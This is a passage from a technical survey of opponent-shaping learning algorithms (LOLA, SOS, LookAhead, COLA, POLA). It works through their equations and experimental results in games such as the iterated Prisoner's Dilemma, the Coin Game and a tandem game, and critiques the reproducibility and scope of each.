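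Lee and colleagues also entered LOLA in a new tournament of nine methods, most of them later opponent shaping methods. LOLA knew each opponent's payoffs but had to fit a model of the opponent from its actions. Mutual cooperation paid 3 per round, and defecting on a cooperator paid 5. LOLA came second with an average of 1.96, behind DUOS with 2.18 and well ahead of the naive learner with 1.64. When LOLA played the naive learner, LOLA got 2.90 and the naive learner 2.60, so the two mostly cooperated. The scores leave out games between copies of the same method, where LOLA did best in 2018.

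### Second-order LOLA and the arms-race question

If a LOLA agent can gain by predicting a naive learner, another agent might gain by predicting the LOLA agent, and a third by predicting that other agent. Foerster and colleagues tested the first of these possibilities with second-order LOLA, which assumes its opponent is a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. Second-order LOLA requires third derivatives, which are very noisy when estimated from samples, so they tested it only with exact gradients.

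The returns below are theirs. The cooperation rates can be calculated from the returns, because each player's normalised return is −2, minus its own cooperation rate, plus twice the other player's.

| Player A | Player B | A's return | B's return | A cooperates | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 | 1% | 1% |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 | 55% | 63% |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 | 96% | 96% |
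| Naive | Second-order | −1.46 | −1.46 | 54% | 54% |
| LOLA | Second-order | −1.14 | −1.17 | 84% | 85% |

When a LOLA player faces a naive learner, the LOLA player scores somewhat higher, but the naive learner does much better than it would against another naive learner. These scores are averages, so they could combine runs in which both players cooperated with runs in which LOLA exploited its opponent.

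We can treat the table as a game in which each player chooses a learning rule. A player does better with LOLA than with naive learning against all three opponents. Against a LOLA opponent, the player gets −1.54 with naive learning, −1.04 with LOLA and −1.17 with second-order LOLA. LOLA is therefore the best reply to LOLA among these rules, so two LOLA players are in equilibrium. Second-order LOLA does worse than LOLA against a LOLA opponent, even though it models that opponent correctly.

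Foerster and colleagues infer that higher-order exploits bring no gain, and suggest that a pair of LOLA players may be stable among local, gradient-based learning rules, but their results support a much narrower claim. They tested three rules in one game with one step size, δ = 0.5, and don't report the number of runs or the spread of results for this comparison. They also didn't test two second-order players against each other. If such a pair got more than −1.14 each, second-order LOLA would be the best reply to itself, and the pair would be another equilibrium.

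A player could change η instead of the order. In the reduced game of the previous section, η alone determined whether a LOLA player extorted a naive learner or shared the gains equally with it. An arms race could therefore take place entirely among first-order LOLA players who assume different learning rates for each other, a possibility the comparison doesn't cover.

The most serious gap is the restriction to gradient rules. An attacker could search over policies or learning rules for one that leads a LOLA player to a bad outcome, even if every small step towards it looked unprofitable. Foerster and colleagues leave such global search methods to future work, and say there should be ways to exploit LOLA unless it is an equilibrium learning strategy.

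The tournament run by Lee and colleagues provides some evidence from outside the family of gradient rules. Two of the entrants, M-FOS and SHAPER, had learned through trial and error over many matches how to steer naive learners. LOLA scored 1.53 per round against M-FOS, which scored 1.66, and 1.77 against SHAPER, which scored 1.92. LOLA finished slightly behind both, but all three scored far below the 3 per round from mutual cooperation, which is closer to a standoff that hurt both players than to successful exploitation. The matches also don't directly test how exploitable LOLA is, because M-FOS and SHAPER hadn't trained against it.

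### The Coin Game

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game as a more complex version of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid that contains one coin, either red or blue. A player collects the coin by moving onto its square, and a new coin of random colour then appears at a random position. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

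A player who leaves the other player's coin alone therefore gives up 1 point and saves the other player 2, the same amounts as when cooperating in LOLA's Prisoner's Dilemma. If a fraction m of the collected coins go to the player of the matching colour, the two players together earn an average of 1 − 2(1 − m) = 2m − 1 points per coin. They earn 1 point per coin if each collects only its own colour, and an average of 0 if both collect coins regardless of colour.

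Cooperation in the Coin Game takes a sequence of moves instead of a single choice. *LOQA* (2024) points out that a player has to learn to pick up coins at all before it can learn whose coins to pick up. The return also has no formula, so Foerster and colleagues used gradients estimated from samples. Their players were recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next and so can respond to what the other player did earlier.

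Each kind of pair played in 10 runs of the experiment. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. LOLA players with access to each other's parameters collected their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and LOLA players with fitted opponent models did so about 60 per cent of the time.

| Players | Own-colour coins | Joint points per coin |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | about 50% | 0 |
| LOLA, fitted opponent model | about 60% | 0.2 |
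| LOLA, true parameters | about 80% | 0.6 |

The last column is calculated from the formula above. Players using the fitted model earned only about a third as much per coin as those with the true parameters, a larger gap than one would expect from the percentages. Their training was also less stable.

Foerster and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise and bias that a fitted model adds to the gradient, since the model cannot recover the actual parameters of the opponent's network. More data would reduce the noise but might not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA can fail in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma even with unlimited data on the opponent if its model represents the policy in an unsuitable way.

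For the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues report the share of own-colour coins and the points per episode. Both measures come from LOLA players facing each other, so they do not show how these players would respond to an opponent that takes every coin. The evidence that LOLA learned to reciprocate is therefore weaker in the Coin Game than in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the policies show that players punish defection.

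Zhao and colleagues, who include Foerster, also report that the original Coin Game code had bugs. For example, when both players reached a coin at the same time, the red player always got it, although both should have collected it. They say these bugs make the original results "irreproducible", but they don't say whether the bugs raised or lowered the reported rate of cooperation.

Zhao and colleagues trained LOLA-DiCE players in their corrected version of the game. The players quickly learned to take every coin and then became highly unstable, with similar results across eight values of the opponent learning rate. The experiment thus failed to find cooperation under conditions that should have been reasonably similar to those of the 2018 work. It does not clearly refute the 2018 result, however, because Zhao and colleagues also used a different estimator, shorter episodes and a larger network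 of another type, which they say may be harder to train.

Lee and colleagues checked LOLA only in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and left it out of their Coin Game tournament. Their version of the Coin Game also differs from the original, with one coin of each colour always on the grid. The 80 per cent figure is therefore still based on 10 runs of faulty code from 2018.

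## Where LOLA fails to settle, and the Stable Opponent Shaping correction

Letcher and colleagues found a LOLA failure that can't be explained by noise, large networks or faulty code, any of which could explain its trouble in the Coin Game. In their game, each player has one parameter and an exact gradient. Two naive learners reach a reasonable outcome, but two LOLA players do worse on average. The shaping term causes the failure, but removing it is not a good solution because it also produces tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their correction, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the term but reduces its weight where it would do harm.

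### Fixed points and equilibria

In a differentiable game with n players, player i controls a vector of real parameters θⁱ, and its return Vⁱ is a twice continuously differentiable function of all players' parameters. The parameters can be probabilities, logits or the weights of a network. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with memory-one policies fits this definition. So does the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake data and another learns to distinguish it from real data.

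Let g = (∇₁V¹, …, ∇ₙVⁿ) be the vector of the players' own gradients. A fixed point is a set of parameters where g = 0, so naive learners who start there stay there. Their behavior near a fixed point depends on J, the matrix of derivatives of g. If a small displacement u moves the players off a fixed point, their gradients become approximately Ju.

A fixed point is stable if uᵀJu ≤ 0 for every u, which means that no displacement produces gradients that push the players further out in the same direction. It is a strict saddle if J has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, in which case some small displacements grow. (Letcher and colleagues work with losses, so their matrix, the "Hessian" of the game, is −J and their inequalities point the other way.)

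"Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games" argues for stable fixed points over Nash equilibria because some equilibria are bad places to stop. Suppose player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and both receive −xy. They can earn as much as they like by moving in opposite directions. For example, x = 10 and y = −10 gives each a payoff of 100. Yet x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because while one parameter is zero, the payoff is zero whatever the other player does. The displacement u = (1, −1) gives uᵀJu = 2, so the origin is a strict saddle, and a good learning rule should leave it.

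Stable fixed points are also easier to work with than Nash equilibria. *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018) shows that no test using only first and second derivatives identifies exactly the Nash equilibria, even with a single player. But a stable fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. In a one-player game with payoff x³, x = 0 meets the definition of a stable fixed point, although the player would gain by raising x.

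The definition allows uᵀJu to equal zero to include cases like matching pennies. Letcher shows that a change of coordinates turns this game into the game with payoffs −xy and xy, in which naive learners spiral outwards. Any displacement from its equilibrium produces gradients perpendicular to that displacement, so uᵀJu = 0.

### Why the shaping term does not vanish

At a fixed point, the first two terms of the full first-order LOLA rule are zero. The naive gradient is zero by definition, and the anticipation term is zero because it is a matrix times player 2's own gradient, ∇₂V², which is also zero there.

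The shaping term, η(∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹, contains ∇₂V¹, the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's return. At the fixed point, player 2 has stopped moving because it cannot improve its own return, but player 1 might still gain a great deal if player 2 moved. The term is therefore usually nonzero, and LOLA players move away from the fixed point.

Two-player zero-sum games and games where both players receive the same payoff are exceptions. In the first, ∇₂V¹ equals −∇₂V², and in the second, it equals ∇₂V². Since ∇₂V² is zero at a fixed point, the shaping term vanishes there. Letcher derives convergence results for LOLA in both kinds of game, which fits LOLA's success in matching pennies.

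Leaving a fixed point can benefit a LOLA player. In the reduced repeated game worked through earlier, a LOLA player with η = 1/4 settled at a point where its own naive gradient was not zero, and it profited there by extorting a naive opponent that adjusted as predicted. Leaving becomes a problem when the opponent doesn't adjust as predicted.

### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues imagine two riders on a tandem who face opposite directions. They push on the pedals with forces x and y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards:

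V¹ = −(x + y)² + 2x and V² = −(x + y)² + 2y

Each player's own gradient is 2 − 2(x + y), so the fixed points are exactly the points on the line x + y = 1, and all of them are stable. On this line player 1 gets 2x − 1 and player 2 gets 1 − 2x, so the payoffs sum to zero.

Here ∇₁∇₂V² = −2 and ∇₂V¹ = −2(x + y), so player 1's shaping term is 4η(x + y). On the line it equals 4η, and player 2's is the same. Both players push harder. Adding the three terms gives each player the gradient

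2[(1 − 2η) − (1 − 4η)(x + y)]

which is zero at x + y = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). With η = 0.1 the sum is 4/3, and the players lose an average of 4/9 each.

All three versions of LOLA fail in this game. The table gives their resting points at η = 0.1. The value for the exact rule uses a formula from Hutter, and the row for the 2018 rule is a direct calculation that leaves out the anticipation term.

| Rule used by both players | x + y at rest | Average payoff |
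|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA, 2018 rule | 1.25 | −0.31 |
| LOLA, full first-order rule | 1.33 | −0.44 |
| LOLA, exact rule | 1.31 | −0.41 |

For positive η, the resting point (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η) exceeds 1 only when η is below 1/4, although Letcher and colleagues write that it always does. From 1/4 upwards, the full first-order rule has no stable resting point, and x + y diverges from almost every starting point. A very small η brings the resting point close to 1 but makes learning very slow, because η is also the players' own step size in Letcher and colleagues' version.

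*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* calls LOLA's behaviour "arrogant". If player 1 raises x, a naive player 2 would respond by lowering y, which helps player 1. A LOLA player 1 therefore raises x, expecting this response. But player 2 is also a LOLA player and raises y for the same reason, so both incur the quadratic penalty. Letcher traces the problem partly to LOLA's assumption that the opponent is naive.

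Against a naive learner the assumption is true, and the same push benefits the LOLA player. If both players take steps of size 0.1 and the LOLA player uses η = 0.1, the formulas above give a sum that settles at 1.125, but the LOLA player's x keeps rising by 0.025 per step and the naive player's y keeps falling by the same amount. The LOLA player therefore gains 0.05 per step while the naive player loses, for as long as training lasts.

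### LookAhead

One way to restore the fixed points is to drop the shaping term and keep the other two. Zhang and Lesser published the resulting rule in 2010, and Letcher and colleagues named it LookAhead in 2018. A LookAhead player still evaluates its gradient at the opponent's predicted parameters, but treats them as constants unaffected by its own choice. This also avoids the timing error in LOLA's derivation.

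LookAhead can settle where naive learning cannot, because each player anticipates the opponent's step. In the game with payoffs −xy and xy, this makes the players spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it. With both rates equal to η, each update multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1.

But LookAhead mostly defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The reason is visible in the reduced game, where player 1's naive gradient is −q for a, its probability of cooperating after player 2 cooperates, and −(1 − q) for b, its probability of cooperating after player 2 defects. LookAhead replaces q, player 2's probability of cooperating, with a predicted value. Both gradients stay negative for any prediction strictly between 0 and 1, so player 1 learns to cooperate less in both situations, however accurate the prediction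 is. Only the shaping term accounts for how a and b affect what player 2 learns.

### How SOS sets the weight

SOS multiplies the shaping term by a weight p between 0 and 1, which gives LookAhead at p = 0 and first-order LOLA at p = 1. It recalculates p at every step because any constant p above zero would still move the players off fixed points.

Let g₀ be the vector of all players' LookAhead gradients and c the vector of all their shaping terms. The user picks two numbers a and b between 0 and 1, unrelated to the probabilities a and b above. Each step then runs as follows.

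1. Compute g, g₀ and c at the current parameters.
2. Set p₁ = 1 if c·g₀ ≥ 0. Otherwise set p₁ to the smaller of 1 and a‖g₀‖²/|c·g₀|.
3. Set p₂ = ‖g‖² if ‖g‖ < b, and p₂ = 1 otherwise.
4. Let p be the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and move all parameters along g₀ + pc.

The limit p₁ keeps the combined step roughly aligned with the LookAhead direction, g₀. If the shaping term points against g₀, p₁ scales it down so that it cancels at most a fraction a of g₀. The dot product of the final step with g₀ is then at least (1 − a)‖g₀‖², which is positive unless g₀ is zero. Shaping therefore cannot stop the players at a point where LookAhead would still move them, as it does under LOLA in the tandem game.

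The limit p₂ shrinks the shaping term near fixed points. Since p₂ is the square of the gradient's length, it shrinks much faster than the gradient as the players approach a fixed point, so SOS behaves almost exactly like LookAhead there.

In the tandem game, suppose two players with η = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5 start at LOLA's resting point, x + y = 4/3. LOLA stops there because each player's LookAhead gradient of −0.53 is cancelled by a shaping term of +0.53. SOS halves the shaping term by setting p₁ = 0.5, which leaves each player with a gradient of −0.27, and the sum begins to fall. At x + y = 1.1, the LookAhead gradient is −0.16 and the unweighted shaping term is 0.44, nearly three times as large. But ‖g‖ is now 0.28, so p₂ reduces the shaping term's weight to 0.08 and the sum keeps falling towards 1.

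How much p₁ reduces the shaping term depends on the game. In the reduced repeated game, with a = b = q = 1/2 and η = 1/4, player 1's LookAhead gradient for its two probabilities is (−1/4, −3/4) and its shaping term is (1, −1). Their dot product is +1/2, so a player who calculates its own weight sets p = 1 and takes the same step as LOLA, which raises its probability of cooperating after cooperation. With two parameters, the shaping term can reverse one component of the LookAhead gradient and still have a positive dot product with the full gradient.

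A player with only one parameter does not have this freedom. Hutter shows this with a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and the other can reject an unequal split, leaving both with nothing. The responder's naive gradient always favours accepting, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder with η = 1 sometimes learns to accept less often, because rejection would push the proposer towards an equal split. An SOS responder never does, because its single gradient must have the same sign as LookAhead's, a constraint that keeps SOS stable but here removes the responder's only means of bargaining.

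Letcher and colleagues use one p for all players, which requires combining everyone's gradients. Hutter points out that this assumes a form of coordination between the players, and instead lets each player compute its own p. Letcher had already proposed this variant, which keeps the convergence guarantees.

### What the theorems guarantee

Letcher and colleagues prove three results about SOS, assuming that the returns have continuous third derivatives:

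- If J is invertible at a stable fixed point, SOS converges to that point from all starting points close enough to it, provided the step size is small enough.
- If SOS converges at all and the step size is small enough, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
- With a small enough step size and a random starting point near a strict saddle, SOS has zero probability of converging to the saddle.

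LookAhead also converges locally and avoids strict saddles, and the proof that SOS converges locally starts with LookAhead. It must show that a small displacement u from the fixed point shrinks at each step. If uᵀJu is negative, the ordinary gradient already pulls the players back. If it is zero, that gradient can at most rotate them around the point, as in matching pennies. Because J is invertible, Ju is not zero, so the anticipation term adds an inward pull proportional to η‖Ju‖². A change of coordinates handles some remaining terms. The result carries over to SOS because near a fixed point p equals ‖g‖², whose value and slope are both zero at the point, so the shaping term has no first-order effect.

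Because the convergence guarantee is local, SOS may still diverge from a poor starting point, as Letcher and colleagues acknowledge. The theorems also require a small enough step size without specifying how small. Willi and colleagues prove that in the game with payoffs xy and −xy, SOS with any step size above 1 diverges from every starting point except the equilibrium.

The tandem game, the example that motivated SOS, has a line of fixed points. The gradients stay at zero along this line, so J is singular and the local convergence theorem, which requires J to be invertible, does not apply. Convergence is still easy to check directly. With a shared p, both players always take the same step, so x − y stays constant and only x + y has to converge.

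None of the three results guarantees cooperation. A stable fixed point can be a poor outcome, and once the players are near one, p₂ switches off the term that might have moved them away from it. Letcher and colleagues chose a small b of 0.1 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to avoid poor fixed points.

The theorems may not apply directly to the policies that matter most in that game. If players store their probabilities as logits, always defecting and tit-for-tat both require infinite parameters, so neither is a fixed point that the players could reach. The case that SOS leads to cooperation therefore depends on experiments.

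### Experiments with SOS

Letcher and colleagues ran 300 training runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients, γ = 0.96 and a step size of 1. They compared SOS and LOLA with naive learning, LookAhead and two methods designed to make learning in games more stable, Consensus Optimisation and Symplectic Gradient Adjustment. SOS and LOLA mostly learned tit-for-tat and earned nearly identical returns, close to −1 per round, while the other four methods mostly defected.

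The tandem game experiment also used 300 runs, this time with a step size of 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. SOS players averaged a payoff of 0 and LOLA players −4/9, as the formulas predict. The SOS weight p fell during training as intended.

Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, ran LOLA and SOS 100 times each and got the same pattern. Both ended at −1 in the repeated dilemma. In the tandem game, SOS players finished within 0.02 of zero, while LOLA players lost about 1.3 each, the value the full first-order formula gives for η = 0.15.

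These two games favor SOS, which matches LOLA in one and beats it in the other, but its advantage can disappear elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues also generated 5,000 random games with two actions per player and payoffs between −7 and 7. SOS averaged 2.58 and LOLA 2.59, compared with a benchmark of 3.50 for the best available outcomes.

Their Stag Hunt experiment shows that stability does not ensure cooperation. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −10. Hunting the stag together and both hunting hares are both equilibria. SOS and LOLA players averaged 0.90, close to the payoff for both hunting hares.

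Letcher and colleagues' largest test was a GAN, with six-layer networks for both players, that had to learn a mixture of several clusters. Naive learning kept jumping between clusters, and LookAhead covered them all only very slowly. SOS and LOLA both learned the full mixture. Letcher and colleagues report that LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations and SOS did not, but they give no data for this. Their claim is therefore only weak evidence that LOLA's failure to settle matters in larger problems.

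The experiments are hard to connect to the theory, mainly because of step size. The guarantees require small steps, and in Letcher and colleagues' method the same number also sets η, the strength of shaping. They obtained tit-for-tat with a step size of 1, but the theorems do not show that 1 is small enough. When Willi and colleagues set both the step size and η to 0.03 in the same game, every method they tested ended in mutual defection. Hutter separates the players' own step size from η, which would allow small steps with strong shaping, but the theorems also require η to be small.

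### Choosing between LOLA and SOS

A player might do better by using LOLA against an SOS opponent, even if both players do better when both use SOS than when both use LOLA. Hutter tested this in the tandem game with 100 runs of each pairing, setting every step size and opponent learning rate to 0.1. Two SOS players earned more than two LOLA players, but a LOLA player exploited an SOS player.

The limit p₁ helps explain the exploitation. When the LOLA player pushes x + y above 1, the LookAhead term lowers the SOS player's y, and p₁ prevents the shaping term from reversing this. With a = 0.5, the first-order formulas give a sum that settles at 1.2, while the LOLA player's x rises by 0.016 per step and the SOS player's y falls by the same amount. This shift continues indefinitely, so the size of LOLA's advantage depends on how long the players train.

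Hutter then considers how developers would choose a learning rule for the players they deploy. LOLA earns more than SOS whichever rule the other side picks, but both sides earn more if both pick SOS than if both pick LOLA, so the choice is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hutter therefore expects competing developers to choose LOLA unless they can coordinate.

Hutter's formula for the two players' total payoff, −2(x + y − 1/2)² + 1/8, has the wrong constant. Expanding the payoffs gives 1/2 instead of 1/8. The best total is therefore 1/2, or 0.25 each if the players share it equally, which matches the optimum that Qiao and colleagues calculate. The error shifts every total by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison between the rules.

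It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond the tandem game. A single player's payoff in that game has no upper limit, so a player who keeps yielding can lose without end. Each rider also adjusts only one number and cannot make its pedalling depend on what the other rider did. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always limit its loss to −2 per round by defecting, and a memory-one policy can punish an opponent who takes too much.

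## Corrections for wrong opponent models and for parameterisation: COLA and POLA

SOS limits the harm that LOLA's shaping term can do, but the term still relies on each player's prediction that the other will take a naive step. When both players use LOLA, both predictions are wrong. Letcher suspected that this inconsistency was why LOLA players leave stable fixed points. Willi and colleagues tested the idea by building players who predict each other correctly, and found that the inconsistency was not the cause.

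Zhao and colleagues identified a separate fault in LOLA. Its update depends on how a policy is parameterised as well as on what the policy does, so two players who start out behaving identically can learn to behave differently.

### Higher-order LOLA

The obvious repair is to predict a LOLA step instead of a naive one. This gives second-order LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues tried in 2018. But two second-order players are also wrong about each other, because each takes the other for an ordinary LOLA player. Repeating the repair gives a sequence of rules. Player 1's step at order n + 1 is

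h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = η ∇₁[V¹(θ¹, θ² + h₂ⁿ)]

where h₂ⁿ is player 2's step at order n. Order 0 assumes an opponent that stands still, which is naive learning, and order 1 is exact LOLA. As in Letcher and colleagues' method, η is both the assumed step size and the actual one.

If the steps converge as n grows, their limit is infinite-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues prove that if the derivatives of the steps also converge, two players using this limit predict each other correctly.

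In the tandem game the steps are easy to calculate by hand. These are the resting points for η = 0.1:

| Order | Assumed partner | x + y at rest | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | stands still | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | order 0 | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| 2 | order 1 | 1.12 | −0.14 |
| 3 | order 2 | 1.19 | −0.23 |
| 4 | order 3 | 1.16 | −0.19 |
| Limit | itself | 1.17 | −0.20 |

The sequence does not always converge. If η = 1 and the riders start at a stable fixed point, where x + y = 1, the naive step is 0, the LOLA step is 4, and the next two orders give steps of 12 and 28. At each higher order, a rider expects a bigger push from its partner. It also expects the partner to push two units less for every unit the rider adds, so it responds to the bigger push by pushing harder. The sequence converges when η is below 3/8 and generally does not converge above that.

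Measurements by Willi and colleagues are consistent with this threshold. The researchers computed the squared difference between the step each player takes and the step that would be right given the other player's step. Going from LOLA to its sixth-order version reduced this error from 2.61 to 0.66 at η = 0.3, barely changed it at η = 0.5, and raised it from 128 to 131,072 at η = 1. Each extra order also requires one more derivative of the returns.

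### COLA's consistency condition

COLA (Consistent LOLA) skips the sequence and looks directly for a pair of steps that fit each other. Let f₁ and f₂ be functions that take both players' parameters and return each player's step. They are consistent if, for all parameters,

f₁(θ¹, θ²) = η ∇₁[V¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂(θ¹, θ²))]

f₂(θ¹, θ²) = η ∇₂[V²(θ¹ + f₁(θ¹, θ²), θ²)]

Willi and colleagues represent f₁ and f₂ by small neural networks. They draw random pairs of parameters, measure how far the two sides of each equation differ, and adjust the networks to shrink the difference. Training needs only second derivatives. Once the networks fit the equations, they freeze the networks and use their outputs to update the players' policies in the game.

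In the tandem game at η = 1, LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA all diverged. COLA players converged, but not to a stable fixed point.

To see why from the condition, suppose neither player moves at some fixed point. Player 1's naive gradient is zero there, so the first equation reduces to (∇₁f₂)∇₂V¹ = 0. In the tandem game ∇₂V¹ is −2 at every fixed point, so player 2's step must not depend on x. But a linear step that is zero all along the line x + y = 1 must be a multiple of x + y − 1, and the only multiple that does not depend on x is zero, so player 2 would never move. Willi and colleagues prove that no linear consistent pair preserves more than one of the game's fixed points, for any η.

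Where the players settle, the condition gives each an average loss of exactly 2η. At η = 0.01 this is 0.020, compared with 0.021 for two LOLA players. Almost all of the loss at small η therefore comes from trying to shape the partner rather than from predicting the partner wrongly.

Competitive gradient descent (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) supports the same reading. Willi and colleagues show that expanding it as a series gives higher-order LookAhead, which has no shaping term, and not the higher-order LOLA that Schäfer and Anandkumar claimed. The method keeps the tandem game's fixed points and defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

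Consistency makes learning steadier. In the game with payoffs −xy and xy, LOLA and SOS diverge for any η above 1. The linear consistent rule converges for every positive η, and does so faster as η grows. COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the even split in the ultimatum game at a high η. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. At high η, SOS and the full first-order version of LOLA crashed, while COLA and exact LOLA swerved.

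The evidence from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker. With η = 1, COLA players earned close to the full cooperative payoff using a noisy form of tit-for-tat. (The paper's introduction says that COLA does not find tit-for-tat, but its results section calls the policy "qualitatively similar".) However, the networks met the consistency condition only roughly. Their mismatch was about 1, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA and near-zero values in the tandem game. At η = 0.03 it was 0.16, larger than ordinary LOLA's 0.002. It is therefore unclear how players that met the condition exactly would behave in this game.

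### The same behaviour, a different step

The earlier reduced repeated game also shows how LOLA depends on parameterisation. Player 2 cooperates with probability q, and player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 cooperates and b after it defects. Storing q as a logit instead of a probability multiplies the shaping term by q²(1 − q)².

At q = 1/2 this is the factor of 1/16 found earlier, and player 1 can compensate by making η 16 times larger. At q = 0.9 the factor is about 1/123, so a 16-fold increase is far too small. The table gives player 1's gradients under the 2018 rule when a = b = 1/2.

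| q | Stored as | η | Gradient of a | Gradient of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | probability | 1/4 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | logit | 4 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.9 | probability | 1/4 | +0.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.9 | logit | 4 | −0.77 | −0.23 |

In the last two rows both players behave identically, yet player 1 learns to reward cooperation in one case and to withdraw the reward in the other. No single η removes the difference, because the factor changes as player 2 learns. A naive player 1's gradient would be the same in both cases, because it depends on the value of q but not on how player 2 parameterises it.

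Neural networks make this worse, because each weight affects the policy in several states at once. Zhao and colleagues gave two networks with the same architecture different weights that produced the same policy, and after a single LOLA update the two policies were very different.

They also isolated the effect without a network. Each player still had five parameters, but one of them now affected all five states. Raising it increased the logit of cooperation after the player had been exploited (CD) and lowered the logit by twice as much in each of the other four states. The players could still represent every memory-one policy. LOLA, which had always found tit-for-tat with ordinary logits, now never found it. With LOLA's usual payoffs, its players cooperated 96 per cent of the time after being exploited and almost never otherwise.

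### POLA's proximal objective

An ordinary gradient step maximises a linear approximation of the return, minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance that the parameters move. Because the penalty measures distance between parameters, the step depends on the parameterisation. POLA (proximal LOLA) instead penalises changes in behaviour, and uses the return itself in place of the approximation.

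Player 1 chooses new parameters φ¹ to maximise

V¹(φ¹, φ²(φ¹)) − β_out D(θ¹, φ¹)

where φ²(φ¹) is player 2's predicted reply, the φ² that maximises

V²(φ¹, φ²) − β_in D(θ², φ²)

D measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over states. For one state with old and new cooperation probabilities p and p′, the divergence is p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). The two β values act like inverse step sizes, so a small β_in corresponds to a large η.

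Both problems depend only on behaviour, so if each has a unique solution, players who start with the same policies end with the same policies, however they store them. In the reduced game, player 1 would predict that q changes by about q(1 − q)/β_in times the slope of player 2's payoff in q, whether player 2 stores a probability or a logit. The step still depends on which measure of behavioural distance is chosen for D.

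Solving these nested problems exactly is usually impossible, so Zhao and colleagues use approximations. In outer POLA, player 1 predicts an ordinary gradient step for player 2, as in LOLA, but repeats its own penalised step until its policy stops changing. This removes most of the dependence on how player 1's policy is parameterised, but not the dependence on how player 2's is. POLA-DiCE estimates returns from sampled episodes and takes a fixed number of steps on each problem. It reduces to LOLA-DiCE when there is one outer step and no penalties.

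### Experiments with neural policies

Zhao and colleagues first used memory-one policies and exact returns, and varied how much cooperation was worth. In LOLA's usual payoffs, cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up. The table shows how often players with neural policies cooperated after mutual cooperation (CC) and after being exploited (CD), averaged over 20 runs.

| Benefit ÷ cost | LOLA, CC | LOLA, CD | Outer POLA, CC | Outer POLA, CD |
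|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 2.3 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

LOLA with a network thus fails mainly when cooperation brings little benefit, while outer POLA cooperates throughout. Outer POLA also cooperated after mutual cooperation in at least 87 per cent of cases under the changed parameterisation where LOLA failed.

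Zhao and colleagues use a loose criterion for saying that outer POLA finds tit-for-tat. A pair of players qualifies if they earn over 80 per cent of the best joint reward and cooperate less than 65 per cent of the time after the opponent defects, whereas strict tit-for-tat never cooperates after a defection. At a ratio of 2, the average policy is just strict enough to make a single defection unprofitable, but at 1.2 an opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains more than it loses. Individual runs may differ from the average. LOLA with one logit per state, by contrast, learned never to cooperate after a defection.

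In the harder experiments, the policies were recurrent networks that could respond to the whole history of play. Each method had 10 runs in the repeated dilemma, with a benefit of twice the cost. LOLA-DiCE players sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to always defect. POLA-DiCE players almost always cooperated with each other, and mostly defected against a fixed opponent that always defected.

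In the Coin Game, on a 3 × 3 grid, POLA-DiCE players came close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 point per step, whereas players who take every coin average 0. Zhao and colleagues also matched the trained players with a scripted opponent that always took the shortest path to the coin. Against it, the POLA players took coins of both colours and scored close to 0, about the best possible result. This shows that their cooperation is conditional, which the 2018 Coin Game results did not show.

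It is less certain that invariance explains the improvement. POLA-DiCE also takes many small steps and limits how far the policy can move, and single-agent methods use similar limits to stabilise training. The Coin Game comparison doesn't separate the benefit of stabler training from that of invariance. The five-parameter experiment is better evidence about parameterisation, because it changed only how the players represented their policies.

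### Computation and knowledge of the opponent

Both corrections require a lot of computation. COLA needs new update functions for every game and every η, and training them took 120,000 steps even for games with one parameter per player. These functions are networks that take both players' full parameters as input. Willi and colleagues tested policies with at most five parameters per player and left larger problems to future work.

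One POLA-DiCE update in the harder experiments took 200 outer steps, each with three batches of 2,000 simulated episodes, or 1.2 million episodes in all. LOLA-DiCE needs two batches per update. A Coin Game run took about a day on one graphics processor, and a run of the full-history dilemma took 8 to 10 hours.
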